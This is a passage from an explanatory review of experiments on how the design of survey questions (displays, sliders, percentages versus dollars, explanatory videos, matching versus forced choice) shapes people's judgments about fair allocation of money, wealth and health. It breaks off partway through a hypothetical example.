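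They also changed the story, because some people in the first experiment had guessed that Zefa dealt with a more serious problem. In the new version, the children in both programmes were in a very similar situation, needed money equally and would receive no other donations. This time most people treated the children equally whichever display they saw. Icons again made a negligible difference. Showing amounts per person made equal treatment slightly more common, both with icons and without. Verma and colleagues describe each of these two comparisons as very weak evidence by itself, and base their conclusion on both showing an effect in the same direction.

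Results also differed less between displays in the second experiment than in the first, which the researchers attribute to the clearer instructions. If they are right, displays influence people most when a question leaves out facts that matter to the answer, such as whether everyone has the same needs.

In both experiments, the per-person text kept the programme totals and added the amounts per child. People who saw it therefore had more information, which may have helped as much as the focus on individuals. The third experiment separated these two possible causes.

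### Forty times as many children

In the third experiment, Verma and colleagues kept Alpha at 3 children but raised Zefa to 120, and they asked each of 495 people to divide $24,600. An equal split still gave each child $200, so Zefa's share was now $24,000. Participants saw text, icons or both. The text and icons could each show either totals or amounts per person, which made eight versions. The researchers measured how far, in dollars, each allocation was from the equal split.

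The main test compared icons arranged by group with icons arranged by person, across all versions of the text. It gave only very weak evidence that per-person icons led to more equal allocations. The icons seemed to matter mainly when the text gave only programme totals. In that case, people who saw per-person icons divided the money more equally than people who saw grouped icons. They also seemed to divide it more equally than people who saw no icons, though the margin of error for that comparison just included zero. When the text already gave the amount per child, neither kind of icon made a detectable difference.

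Icons without any text may have made allocations less equal. The researchers report this pattern but had not set out to test it, so it is little more than a reason for caution about purely pictorial questions.

Difficulty with arithmetic probably explains a good part of these results. If someone gives Zefa $20,000 of the $24,600, the totals seem to strongly favour the larger programme, but this is only $167 per child in Zefa and $1,533 per child in Alpha. Most people who made a mixed allocation in the third experiment explained that they had given Zefa more because it had more children, so they adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. In the first experiment, 44 people described a calculation in their explanations, and eight of them still missed the equal split. When amounts per child are displayed, people don't have to do the division themselves. People who saw only per-person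 text or only per-person icons made the fastest decisions, which is consistent with this explanation.

Verma and colleagues designed the experiments with a more emotional explanation in mind, which psychologists call compassion fade. People's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of people in need, and may even shrink. Someone affected by compassion fade would give Zefa more than Alpha but less than a proportional share for its 120 children, which is the mixed pattern. The per-person display could weaken compassion fade by drawing attention to individuals, but it also helps people with the sums, and these experiments cannot separate the two effects. The researchers conclude that compassion fade was fairly mild in their setting, since so many people chose the equal split.

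Ali and colleagues' groups were the same size, which also helps explain why they found so little difference between showing hours per person and showing group totals. When groups are the same size, equal totals also mean equal amounts per person, so switching displays doesn't change how the groups compare. With groups of 3 and 120 children, the two displays suggest very different splits.

### Whose idea of fairness?

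Verma and colleagues chose to define fairness as equal amounts per person, which is exactly the quantity the per-person display shows. If they had defined it as equal support for each programme, the display of totals would have made a fair division easier to achieve. Their experiments are therefore stronger evidence that people tend to equalise the number they can see than evidence that per-person displays make people fairer.

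Giving each child an equal amount is a natural standard here, particularly in the second experiment, where the story made the children's needs the same. It is less natural when needs differ or when a dollar achieves more in one programme than in the other. The researchers acknowledge that their notion of fairness is simplified and that almost no real decision about aid meets its assumptions.

Participants also had no reason to think that an equal split would reduce the total, because the charity had the same sum to spend wherever they set the slider. The experiments therefore test which kind of equality people aim for, but don't estimate how averse people are to inequality.

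### What a picture can add

Designers often use icons of people to try to make statistics easier to grasp or more moving. Readers seem to like rows of these icons, but not single ones. In an experiment reported in *What Catches the Eye?*, Das, Pelia and colleagues (2026) showed 65 people pairs of mock newspaper pages about unemployment and asked which page they preferred. Compared with the average page, people chose pages with a row of person icons 8.3 percentage points more often, pages with a bar chart 6.1 points more often, and pages with a single icon 14.4 points less often. A row of icons or a bar can show a proportion, which a single icon cannot. Marking 50 and 100 per cent on a scale had a much larger effect, of 34.6 points.

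These are preferences between graphics, and a graphic that readers like may not change their judgments. In Verma and colleagues' first two experiments, the icons repeated information from the text and had little effect. In the third, the icons helped when they gave a quantity that the text didn't.

People judge a thing more favourably when it is described by its good side (a glass that is half full) than by its bad side (a glass that is half empty). Psychologists call this attribute framing. Earlier studies had found that pictures weaken the effect, and Gamliel and Kreiner (2013) ran three experiments to find out why, reported in *Is a picture worth a thousand words?* They varied whether the message was verbal or visual separately from whether it presented one side or both, and found that presenting both sides reduced the framing effect.

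A picture of 100 patients, with 80 in one colour and 20 in another, shows both those who survive and those who die. The sentence "80 per cent survive" leaves the reader to work out how many die. If pictures help because they show both groups, a sentence that gives both numbers should have much of the same benefit, and a picture that shows only the survivors should have little. This would fit Jou and colleagues' result with the disease problem, where a fuller story almost removed the effect of the wording.

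Pictures can also mislead by themselves. Kreiner and Gamliel point out in *Are highly numerate individuals invulnerable to attribute framing bias?* that many studies have found that graphical displays reduce framing bias, but more recent work has found a significant framing effect with graphics. So a survey designer cannot assume that replacing words with a chart makes a question neutral.

### Equal tokens and unequal pay

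Many things that people divide have several parts. Workers receive salary, holidays and pensions, and citizens differ in income, health and free time. A question about how to divide these things usually covers one part and leaves the others as they are. In *Equity Concerns are Narrowly Framed*, Exley and Kessler (2020) ran experiments with more than 3,300 participants to test whether people who care about equality take the other parts into account.

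The main experiment used small tokens worth one cent and large tokens worth two cents. Each of 400 online workers decided how to take 80 cents from two other people who held some of each. They could take 20 cents from one person and 60 from the other, the reverse, or 40 from each. Every worker faced each situation twice, once with the cuts in small tokens and once with the same cuts in large tokens. For any given split, the type of token made no difference to how much money anyone ended up with.

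In one situation, the first person began with 140 small tokens and 70 large ones, worth $2.80. The second began with 100 small tokens and 70 large ones, worth $2.40. The workers chose as follows:

| Cut to first person / second person | Final pay of first / second | Chosen with small tokens | Chosen with large tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cents / 20 cents | $2.20 / $2.20 | 66% | 47% |
| 40 cents / 40 cents | $2.40 / $2.00 | 28% | 47% |
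| 20 cents / 60 cents | $2.60 / $1.80 | 6–7% | 6–7% |

Taking 60 cents from the first person and 20 from the second always makes their total pay equal. With small tokens, it also leaves each person with 80 tokens. With large tokens, it leaves the first person with 40 and the second with 60, which looks unequal. Many workers then preferred to take 20 large tokens from each person, which left both with 50 tokens but made the second person 40 cents poorer than the first.

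Exley and Kessler call this a concern for narrow equity, meaning that people equalise the part they are dividing rather than the whole. Across the situations they studied, people were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely to choose an option when it equalised the tokens they were dividing.

The effect can reverse which person ends up with more money. Suppose the first person again has 140 small tokens and 70 large ones, and the second has 100 small and 90 large. Both sets are worth $2.80, so taking 40 cents from each keeps their pay equal. Equalising the small tokens means taking 60 from the first person and 20 from the second, which leaves the second person 40 cents richer. Equalising the large tokens instead means taking 10 from the first and 30 from the second, which leaves the first person 40 cents richer. In such cases, participants equalised the tokens and made the pay unequal in 28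 to 29 per cent of choices, and kept the pay equal in 56 to 58 per cent.

A preference for even cuts cannot explain this pattern, because people who always take the same amount from both would choose the same option with either token. But that preference makes it harder to tell how common narrow equity is. When an even cut also equalised the tokens, as it did with large tokens in the table, 47 to 48 per cent of choices favoured it over equal pay. Some of the people who made those choices may only have wanted to cut evenly. Exley and Kessler therefore treat 28 and 48 per cent as lower and upper bounds on how often people put narrow equity ahead of equal pay.

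They also tested whether the effect came from poor arithmetic. In a later version, participants had to work out the cash value of several sets of tokens, including one of 140 small and 40 large tokens, before they could take part. The 284 who answered correctly still favoured narrow equity, by 9 to 13 points. The effect was larger, at 18 to 21 points, among those who also passed attention checks. If carelessness had caused the effect, it would have been smaller in this group. The effect also persisted when the tokens were worth five times as much, when participants gave tokens instead of taking them, and when their own pay was at stake.

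Exley and Kessler doubt that people want equal tokens for their own sake, because nobody has a reason to value a cent from a small token differently from a cent from a large one. They suggest that people simplify the problem by applying their idea of fairness to the part they can control. In Verma and colleagues' experiments, the obstacle was probably arithmetic, such as dividing $24,000 by 120, whereas many of the token workers could add up the totals and still did not base their choice on them.

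### Time, money and company shares

Exley and Kessler then replaced the tokens with money and time. Participants took time from other people by making them do more of a dull task, counting the zeros in strings of digits. The researchers first measured how much money each participant would give up to avoid extra tasks, and used this as that participant's exchange rate between money and time.

People equalised time more readily than money. 36 per cent equalised time and 19 per cent equalised money, even when this made the totals unequal and an even cut would have kept them equal. This result is harder to interpret than the one with tokens. Someone may believe that workloads should be equal even if extra pay would compensate for extra work, and an exchange rate based on a person's own time does not account for that belief. The gap between time and money may therefore reflect people's values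 as well as their focus on one part of the problem.

The published version of the research, *Equity Concerns Are Narrowly Framed* (Exley and Kessler, 2024), extends the finding to more realistic applications, including tax. In a related experiment on pay, reported in *Inequality Aversion When the Reward is Scarce*, Bao and Wu found that workers treated salary and company shares as separate matters and disliked inequality in shares more. Bao and Wu link this difference to the display, because shares seem scarcer when people see them as percentages.

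The York question also lets respondents change how many healthy years the rich and the poor have, but not their incomes. Some respondents may consider health alone and try to equalise it as they would if the groups had the same income, while others may favour the poor in health partly to make up for their having less money. Both kinds of reasoning can lead to the same answer, and researchers cannot tell from the questionnaire which one a respondent used.

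### Shares of wealth or dollars

The choice between percentages and dollars is central to a dispute over how much inequality Americans want. In *Building a Better America* (2011), Norton and Ariely surveyed 5,522 Americans in December 2005. They first showed people pairs of unlabelled pie charts, with a slice for each fifth of a population, from richest to poorest. Respondents chose which country they would join if they would be placed at random anywhere from the richest position to the poorest. About 92 per cent preferred a chart based on Sweden to one based on the United States. Support was similar across parties, at 90.2 per cent among people who had voted for George W. Bush and 93.5 per cent among those who had voted for John Kerry.

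The researchers then asked what percentage of American wealth each fifth owned, and what percentage it should own. On average, people thought the richest fifth owned about 59 per cent and should own 32 per cent. It actually owned about 84 per cent.

Eriksson and Simpson (2012), in *What do Americans know about inequality?*, suspected that asking for percentages produced these very egalitarian answers. They gave people the same question and also a version in dollars, which asked for the average wealth of a household in each fifth. Each fifth contains the same number of households, so the ratio between the richest and poorest fifths' shares of total wealth equals the ratio between their average household wealth. A person with consistent views should therefore give the same ratio of rich to poor in both versions.

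People gave very different answers depending on whether they answered in percentages or dollars. Their ideal was for the richest fifth to have 4 times as much as the poorest fifth when they answered in percentages, and 50 times as much when they answered in dollars. Their estimates of the actual gap differed even more, at about 20 times in percentages and 1,500 times in dollars. The true ratio is on the order of 1,000.

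Eriksson and Simpson attribute the low ratios to anchoring, a tendency to start from a convenient number and adjust it too little. With five groups, the convenient number is 20 per cent each, which Norton and Ariely's instructions had also mentioned as the answer for anyone who wanted complete equality. To test this explanation, Eriksson and Simpson asked people about schoolteachers' salaries, which vary little, and visits to web pages, which vary enormously. When people answered in dollars or visits, they gave ratios of 2.4 for teachers and around 1,000 for web pages. When they answered in percentages, every ratio fell between 5 and 21.

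Answers in percentages therefore implied more inequality in teachers' salaries than answers in dollars did. If people always started from complete equality and adjusted too little, the percentages should have implied less inequality. Eriksson and Simpson suggest that people may start from a typical, moderately unequal distribution instead. Under either explanation, answers in percentages depend only weakly on the subject people are asked about.

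### What people stood by

In a further survey, Eriksson and Simpson explained the connection between the two questions to 300 people and asked which answer better matched their views. On the actual gap, 70.2 per cent chose the larger ratio. On the ideal gap, a slim majority of 56.8 per cent chose 50 to 1, the answer in dollars, and the rest chose 4 to 1. People could choose only between these two ratios, so someone who wanted 10 to 1 could not say so.

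Norton and Ariely (2013), *American's desire for less wealth inequality does not depend on how you ask them*, replied that the disagreement was smaller than it looked, because people wanted much less inequality than they thought existed whichever question they answered. The reply is correct about the direction. People's ideal ratio was a fifth of the one they believed to exist when they answered in percentages (4 against 20), and a thirtieth when they answered in dollars (50 against 1,500). Measured as a proportional reduction, the dollar question made people look more eager for change, even though the ideal society they described was less equal than the one they described in percentages.

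The ratios in dollars are also unstable because they depend on the small estimate for the poorest fifth. In the survey of 300, the median estimates were $6,000 for the poorest fifth and $1,500,000 for the richest, a ratio of 250. The earlier ratio of 1,500 came from an estimate of $1,000 for the poorest fifth, so a difference of $5,000 in what people imagine a poor household owns changes the ratio sixfold. Asking in dollars avoids pulling answers towards 20 per cent, but it does not measure precisely what people want.

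The two sides also disagree about the mechanism. Norton and Ariely suggest that percentages make people think of a fixed pie, in which more for the rich must mean less for the poor, and that this prompts concern about equality. People who answer in dollars can make one group richer without taking anything from another. Eriksson and Simpson (2013), in *The available evidence suggests the percent measure should not be used to study inequality*, think the percentage question is too hard. They object that the fixed-pie explanation cannot account for why people also misjudge the popularity of web pages, where fairness is not a concern.

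To show this, they gave 100 people the average wealth of each fifth in an imaginary country: $1,000,000, $200,000, $50,000, $10,000 and $1,000. The averages add up to $1,261,000, so the richest fifth owns about 79 per cent of the wealth, the next 16 per cent, the middle 4 per cent and the poorest two less than 1 per cent between them. Thirty-seven people thought nobody could work out the percentages from this information, and 48 thought it was possible but did not know how. The other 15 tried, and six of them got it wrong, usually by answering 20 per cent for every group.

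This is strong evidence that most people who answer in percentages are not converting a clear picture of rich and poor households. It is weaker evidence against the view that the idea of a fixed pie also influences the ideal distribution, where fairness does matter. The difficulty of the task could distort all the answers, and the idea of a fixed pie could make the ideal ones even more equal.

The choice of question also affects how divided the public appears. When asked in percentages, the median liberal wanted the richest fifth to have 3 times as much as the poorest, and the median conservative wanted 5 times as much. When asked in dollars, they wanted 50 times and 200 times as much. Norton and Ariely had emphasised how closely different groups of Americans agreed about the ideal distribution, but some of that agreement may have come from people of all political views starting near the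 same number.

These objections mostly don't apply to Norton and Ariely's pie charts, because choosing between two pies takes no arithmetic. In the American chart, the poorest two-fifths of the population owned 0.3 per cent of the wealth, a slice about one degree wide. The Swedish chart showed income, not wealth, because Swedish wealth is also concentrated at the top and would have made the contrast less clear. People overwhelmingly preferred the more equal of these two stylised distributions. But the charts did not show how rich either country was, so nobody had to decide how much total wealth to give up for a more equal distribution.

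## Do interactive questionnaires and explanatory videos inform people or steer them?

In several of the experiments so far, people struggled to work out the consequences of their choices. A researcher can respond by changing the question or by teaching people to understand it. Cookson and colleagues tried teaching. They suspected that the York question itself produced much of the levelling down, so they made a spreadsheet that showed the consequences of each choice and an animated debate about fairness, both of which drew attention to total health as well as to the gap between rich and poor. Both tools changed people's answers a great deal, but it is hard to tell how much of the change came from better understanding.

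### The York experiment

In spring 2014, 60 members of the public each received £50 to attend one of two five-hour Saturday events at the University of York. Everyone first attended a half-hour session in which the lead investigator presented facts about health inequality and participants answered questions about the welfare state and redistribution.

The researchers had randomly assigned people on arrival to a paper questionnaire or a spreadsheet. The paper group compared the usual seven pairs of programmes. They sat in small groups with a facilitator and could talk to each other, but answered individually. The spreadsheet group went to a computer room, where a researcher took them through a tutorial. They used a slider, instead of the seven pairs, to change how many healthy years programme B gave the poorest fifth. The screen showed how each change affected total health and the gap between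 rich and poor.

Both groups then watched the video, in which characters argued for different choices based on principles such as maximising total health or equalising health. Participants filled in a booklet of comprehension questions about the video and answered the original questionnaire again.

The researchers excluded one person who had clearly misunderstood the question, which left 29 people in the paper group and 30 in the spreadsheet group. Converted from percentages into people, the results were as follows:

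| Category | Paper, before the video | Paper, after the video | Spreadsheet, before the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-rich | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Health maximiser | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Weighted prioritarian | 7 | 22 | 10 |
| Strict egalitarian | 22 | 6 | 7 |

"Strict egalitarian" covers both maximin and levelling-down answers. In the paper questionnaire, the share of these answers fell from 75.9 to 20.7 per cent after the video. In the spreadsheet version, it was 23.3 per cent from the start.

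The video and the spreadsheet reduced strict egalitarian answers to about the same level, but different answers replaced them. After the video, the paper group had 15 more weighted prioritarians and one health maximiser. Before either group watched the video, the spreadsheet group had only three more weighted prioritarians than the paper group, but 13 more people who gave the poor no priority. The spreadsheet group's answers did not change significantly after the video. Eleven of the 30 still gave the poor no priority, of whom four were pro-rich and seven were health maximisers.

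Most people remained averse to inequality with either tool. The median Atkinson parameter was 10.9 on paper after the video, and 5.4 with the spreadsheet both before and after the video. These values imply weights of 7.0 and 2.6 on the poorest fifth, so the median respondent gave priority to the poor with both tools, but the weight was nearly three times as large on paper.

### The case that the tools corrected a misunderstanding

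Either tool could have reminded people of total health if they had overlooked it. The spreadsheet showed the loss in total health that came with equality, and a character in the video argued for avoiding that loss.

The similar fall in strict egalitarian answers supports this interpretation, because the spreadsheet had much the same effect as the video without any characters or arguments to persuade people. The video also did not simply convert people to maximising health, since only one person in the paper group ended up with that view. Most moved to a position that considers both total health and the gap, as one would expect of people who had previously considered only the gap.

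However, the experiment did not measure whether participants understood the question better afterwards. Cookson and colleagues did not ask them to explain their thinking, and acknowledge that the tools may have worked by making people think more slowly, or in some other way. No group answered the paper questionnaire twice without seeing the video, so repetition and further conversation could also have contributed to the change. The spreadsheet group's stable answers suggest that repetition alone has little effect, although that group started with fewer strict egalitarians.

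### The case that the tools steered people

The slider began at the top of its scale, where programme B gives the poorest fifth 8 years, and leaving it there counts as a pro-rich answer. The researchers chose this position to match the first pair in the paper version. But on paper, people have to reject programme B in one of the first two pairs to count as pro-rich, while with the spreadsheet they only have to stop moving the slider too soon. Cookson and colleagues are puzzled by the increase in answers that gave the poor no priority and suggest the starting position as a possible cause.

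The video had its own imbalances. The character who put equality above everything had the label "Socialist", which might put off people who accept large differences in income but think it very unfair for the poor to die younger. The character who combined elements of the other views had the label "pragmatic" and spoke last and longest. Most of the paper group then adopted a similar mixed view. But the Socialist spoke first and was the only character to speak twice, and some viewers may take "pragmatic" to mean unprincipled. The researchers also expect "Socialist" to be less off-putting in Britain than in the United States.

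Cookson and colleagues also worried about the opening session. It presented facts without arguing for a view, but half an hour on health inequality may have made the subject seem especially important, or suggested that the researchers wanted egalitarian answers. If so, the session was part of the reason 75.9 per cent began as strict egalitarians, and the tools may have reversed an effect that the researchers had created. The tools might then have less effect on people who have had no such introduction. Ali and colleagues found that extreme answers were less common online than at similar events in York, which fits this explanation, but they did not assign people to the two settings at random.

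The paper group also worked in a more sociable setting and the spreadsheet group in a more private one, so comparing their answers partly compares the settings. People in the paper group might have found a pro-rich answer awkward to give at a table where others were discussing the question, whereas each person in the computer room had their own screen.

Nobody recorded the opening presentation, so outsiders cannot check it for bias. The video and the spreadsheet are public, and every participant received the same content. Cookson and colleagues regard this as an important advantage over a live lecture, because anyone can judge whether the material is education or propaganda. Their colleagues and reviewers pointed out several possible biases in the video. Measuring how much any imbalance influenced people would require an experiment.

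### How strongly does a slider's starting position pull?

Brucks and Levav (2026), in *Kinesthetic Properties of Response Scales Yield Different Judgments*, compared sliders with radio buttons, the small circles people click to choose a point on a scale. In experiments with more than 22,000 participants, people who dragged a slider gave answers closer to its starting point, so starting it on the right moved their answers to the right. Eye-tracking showed that slider users looked more at the options near the start. Brucks and Levav conclude that dragging past an option makes people consider it.

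The effect is small. In Stanford University's *Why clicks and movements matter in digital survey responses* (2025), people who rated the statement "I am bossy" from 1 to 8 averaged 3.77 with a slider and 4.02 with buttons. The difference is less than 4 per cent of the length of the scale. The York slider covered about six years, so a shift of the same proportion would be about 0.2 years, far too little to turn a typical answer into a pro-rich one. Most people already have some idea of how bossy they are, so the effect could be stronger for an unfamiliar question about national health programmes.

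*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) provides a formula that shows how strong the pull would need to be. It assumes that moving a slider takes effort, so people choose a position that minimises the sum of two costs. One is the squared distance from the answer they intend, and the other is γ times the squared distance from the starting position. The result is a weighted average:

reported answer = (1 − λ) × intended answer + λ × starting position

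where λ = γ / (1 + γ). When λ is zero the starting position has no influence, and as λ approaches 1 people hardly move the slider.

The York slider started at 8 years, and answers above 7 counted as pro-rich. Someone who intended to answer 6.5, which gives the poor slight priority, would appear pro-rich if the starting point pulled their answer more than a third of the way towards 8 (λ > 1/3). Someone who intended to answer 3.5, the median on paper after the video, would appear pro-rich only if λ were more than about 0.78. A moderate pull could misclassify people close to the boundary, but only a very strong one could misclassify people with a strong preference for equality. The pull matters more for the median. If λ were a third for everybody, a median of 3.5 would become 5, a shift equal to the entire difference between the two groups' medians after the video.

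Nobody can estimate λ, the pull of the slider's starting position, from the York results, because the slider always started in the same place. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* used random starting positions, which made it possible to estimate the pull and correct for it.

Other experiments confirm that the starting position can affect answers, but their results differ on when and in which direction. Maineri, Bison and Luijkx (2021), in *Slider bars in multi-device web surveys*, found that the initial position of the handle affected answers in two surveys of students at the University of Trento. *Where Should I Start?* reports four experiments in which the starting value attracted extra answers on scales with 101 points but had no consistent effect on scales with 7 or 21. The York slider had about 60 steps, each a tenth of a year, so it falls between these cases. Thomas, Kyung and colleagues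 (2019), in *Slider Scale or Text Box*, found that people chose payments closer to the far end of the range when they used a slider than when they typed the amount. The far end of the York slider was levelling down, so this tendency would have made answers more egalitarian.

These experiments mostly concern ratings and payments rather than choices between groups. Pro-rich answers also appear without a slider, which is a more direct reason to doubt that the slider created the pro-rich minority. Robson and colleagues' online survey in England used the York video and the ordinary seven pairs, and 15.6 per cent of respondents were pro-rich. Some people may give such answers because they are responding by themselves, and so either feel freer to give them or pay less attention.

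Some researchers avoid the problem by removing the starting position. In *Is intuition really cooperative?*, an experiment on contributions to a shared fund, participants saw an empty bar, and the handle appeared only where they clicked. They also practised with the slider before they read about the decision. *Visual Decoding Operators* (2026) used a similar design to study how people read charts. Hiding the handle may lead more people to skip questions, as *Where Should I Start?* found with 101-point scales.

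### Does seeing the total make people maximise it?

The York spreadsheet showed total health, and a sixth of its users maximised it. Perhaps people try to increase whatever number they are shown, just as participants in other experiments equalised whichever quantity they could see.

A later experiment with similar feedback gives little support to this idea. Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti (2023), in *Aversion to Health Inequality*, asked 337 people in Britain to divide a budget between three imaginary individuals. Some individuals gained more health than others from the same resources, so dividing health equally usually lowered the total. Participants used a separate slider for each individual, and the screen continuously showed total health and the gap between the healthiest and least healthy. Nobody maximised total health. More than three-quarters were willing to give more resources to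 those who benefited less from them, and the median Atkinson parameter was 3.2 when the individuals were anonymous.

People can evidently see the total fall and still choose a more equal division. But all participants saw the same display, so the experiment cannot show how much the feedback changed their choices. Showing the gap beside the total may also have encouraged people to reduce the gap. Dividing a budget between three individuals also differs from choosing between national programmes, and it left less room for levelling down because participants had to spend the whole budget.

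### The video outside York

Neither of two later surveys that used the York video or a version of it shows that watching it reliably leads people to moderate views. In the English survey, 51 per cent of respondents were weighted prioritarians and 27 per cent levelled down. In the American survey by Shimamoto and colleagues, people watched a three-minute version between two rounds of the questionnaire. Even in the second round, 45 per cent gave maximin or levelling-down answers, more than twice the share in York after the full video.

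The American respondents may also have paid little attention to the trade-off. Only 440 of the 965 gave answers that fitted a recognised category. Of these, 132 chose programme A in all seven pairs and 154 chose programme B in all seven, so 65 per cent never switched. The York participants had spent a morning on the subject, with facilitators and a booklet that encouraged them to reflect on the video. This time and support may have contributed as much as the video.

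### What comprehension checks add

The best recent evidence that confusion produces extreme answers comes from the Dutch survey by Robson and colleagues, where both extremes were rarer among people who gave higher-quality responses. The researchers graded quality partly on seven questions that all 1,101 people answered before the main task. Two were about reading a graph and five about the consequences of pairs of programmes, such as which gave more total health and which narrowed the gap more.

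The Dutch finding supports the view that the York video corrected a misunderstanding, because the video also moved people from an extreme to the middle. The spreadsheet's effect is harder to explain this way. If the spreadsheet had only improved people's understanding, it should not have produced eight pro-rich answers when the paper version produced none.

This evidence is a correlation, however, and people who did well on the checks may have differed in other ways that affected their views. The standard for inclusion in the main analysis was also fairly low. Respondents needed one correct answer out of two on graphs and three out of five on consequences, with three options for each question, so about 12 per cent of people guessing at random would have passed both parts. Even so, people who met only this standard gave answers much like those of people who got everything right. Both groups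 differed greatly from the people who failed, which suggests that a basic grasp of the question matters more than a perfect score.

The results of a check also depend on what it tests. Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti excluded 44 people who got at least three of five questions wrong. Those people made more erratic choices but were not significantly more or less averse to inequality. This need not contradict the Dutch result, because the questions mainly tested whether people could use the sliders and work out how much health a given amount of resources would produce. None tested whether people knew which division gave more health in total, so a person could pass and still overlook the trade-off.

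Another sign of learning is that answers become less random, since people who understand a question better should answer it more consistently. *Understanding the Impact of Different Modes of Information Provision on Preferences* compared an animation with a leaflet in a British survey about screening newborn babies. The choices of people who saw the animation had about 9 per cent less random error (plausible range 1 to 18 per cent). But a video that persuaded everybody to follow one simple rule would also make their answers more consistent, so this measure alone cannot separate learning from steering.

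### How to separate learning from steering

A better test would measure understanding separately from opinion. People could answer factual questions like the Dutch ones before and after using a tool, including whether a programme leaves both groups with less than the alternative. A control group would answer the same questions twice without the tool. If the tool teaches people, scores should rise more in the group that uses it, and opinions should change most among those who had misunderstood the consequences. Someone who correctly answers that a programme gives both groups less, and still chooses it, is levelling down deliberately.

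If people who understood everything at the start changed their minds as much as others did, the tool must have done more than correct mistakes. It might have steered them or given them a good argument they had not considered. Asking people for their reasons would help distinguish these possibilities, since someone persuaded by an argument should be able to give it.

Researchers can also test for steering by changing the features that might cause it. The slider could start at the pro-rich end for half the participants and the egalitarian end for the rest. Different versions of the video could remove the labels and let the Socialist speak last. If answers follow these changes, researchers can measure the steering by comparing versions, without deciding which answer is correct. If answers stay the same, those features probably do not steer people. This experiment would need many more than the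 59 people in York, because it would have to compare several versions and separate people who understood the question from those who did not.

Even then, someone would have to choose what to include. A video that omitted the case for levelling down might be factually accurate and still influence the result. Cookson and colleagues accept that it takes a value judgment to decide whether a tool gives people a fuller understanding or a new bias.

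## Does the form of the answer change which group gets priority?

Even people who fully understand a question can give only the answers it allows. Suppose a health service can afford one of two projects, which would save either 100 women or 100 men. Someone who thinks the projects are equally good can express this by giving them the same rating, but not by picking one. Each of the main forms of answer leaves something out:

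| Form of answer | What people can express | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice: pick one project | Which project they would pick | How strong the preference is, and whether they have one at all |
| Choice with an "equal" option | A preference or indifference | How strong the preference is, and what they mean by "equal" |
| Matching: fill in the number that makes the projects equally good | Indifference, or a preference and its strength | Any refusal to trade one group against the other |
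| Rating: score each project | How good each project seems, including ties | How much of one they would give up for the other |
| Ranking: put several projects in order | An order | The size of the gaps, and usually ties |
| Dividing a budget | A compromise between the projects | Why they chose that split |

Some questionnaires combine these forms. The York question, for example, uses both choice and matching. AI companies often ask people to rank a model's responses.

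A neutral answer can be hard to interpret. People who divide a budget evenly may value both groups equally, or they may prefer one group but not want to leave the other with nothing.

### Matching first, choosing later

*Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice* (Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues, 2020) compares the answers the same people gave in two forms. The researchers approached 1,007 people at two Swedish university campuses with a paper questionnaire about pairs of medical projects. The projects in each pair differed in one respect, such as the patients' sex or age, and one number was missing. Participants filled in the number that would make the projects equally attractive. At least a month later, 150 of them chose between the projects they had matched. In a second study, 435 Americans did both tasks online in one sitting.

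The researchers told people to choose at random if they found the projects equally attractive, and gave the Americans a link to a random number generator. If everyone had followed these instructions, each project would have received about half the choices. The table shows how people actually chose, with the Swedish figures first.

| Patients compared | Valued both groups equally when matching | Chose the first group | Chose the first group after valuing both equally |
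|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 88% / 95% | 85% / 82% | 84% / 82% |
| Own country or another | 76% / 81% | 90% / 88% | 94% / 90% |
| Children or adults | 31% / 57% | 80% / 88% | 82% / 88% |
| Other patients or smokers and drinkers | 30% / 46% | 83% / 83% | 89% / 83% |
| Existing or future patients | 19% / 15% | 81% / 86% | 100% / 98% |

Nearly everyone gave men's and women's lives the same value in the matching task, yet more than four in five then chose to help the women. Among the Americans who had valued the sexes equally, 91 per cent of women and 74 per cent of men did so.

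The order of the projects explains little of this. The Swedes always saw the women's project first, and 61 per cent of them picked the first project when the two were identical. But the Americans saw the projects in varying order and split almost evenly between identical ones, and 82 per cent of them still chose the women's project.

### The prominence effect

Erlandsson and colleagues link these results to the prominence effect, which the psychologist Paul Slovic discovered in 1975. In one of Slovic's examples, people compared two baseball players, one of whom had a better batting average (how often a player hits the ball successfully). They filled in how many home runs that player would need to be as valuable as the other. When they later chose between players they had matched this way, they tended to pick the one with the better average.

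The usual explanation is that people making a choice look for a reason they can defend, such as one option being better on the most important attribute. Matching requires them to weigh one quantity against another, so the less important attribute counts for more than it does in a choice. In the medical dilemmas, the type of patient seems to have been more prominent than the number of lives saved.

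When the groups are men and women, Erlandsson and colleagues suggest that people also want to give socially acceptable answers. In a matching task, the acceptable answer is to value the sexes equally. A forced choice doesn't allow a neutral answer, so people choose the option that is easier to justify, which is helping the women.

### A hidden preference or a broken tie?

Forced choice may instead only show how people break ties. Someone who values men and women equally still has to pick a project, and a small reason can decide it, such as an old custom of rescuing women first. On this reading, the choices of the 82 per cent do not show that they think women's lives are worth more.

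Erlandsson and colleagues argue that people who were truly indifferent would have chosen at random. But if two projects are equally good, picking the women's project is not a mistake. They also cite earlier research that found people consider coin tosses fair but inappropriate for life-and-death decisions. The instruction to choose at random strengthens their argument, though they did not record how many people followed it.

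People who matched unequal numbers provide a better test. Someone who decides that saving 100 children is as good as saving 150 adults later chooses between those two projects, so choosing the children means saving 50 fewer people. Of those who had valued children more highly, 73 per cent of the Swedes and 83 per cent of the Americans still chose the children. The results were similar for existing and future patients, at 74 and 82 per cent. If people had only needed a small reason to break a tie, the extra lives would have been an obvious reason to choose the larger group.

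This is good evidence for the prominence effect, but Erlandsson and colleagues mention anchoring on the printed figure of 100 as another possible explanation. Someone who wrote 150 adults might have needed 200 to be indifferent, in which case the two projects were never equal for that person. Matching is also easy to misunderstand. A person who thinks an adult's life is worth three-quarters of a child's might write 75 adults, when the correct answer is 133.

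The test is almost useless for comparing men and women, because so few people valued them differently. Only 10 Swedes and 15 Americans had valued women more highly, and of these, 7 Swedes and 9 Americans chose to save the smaller number of women. Tie-breaking therefore remains a plausible explanation for the most striking result.

### One hundred people, four results

An imaginary survey shows how much the form of the answer can matter. A hundred people compare a project that would save 100 women with another that would save men, and write how many men the second must save to be as good as the first. Ninety value the sexes equally and write 100, six value women somewhat more and write 120, and four value men somewhat more and write 80.

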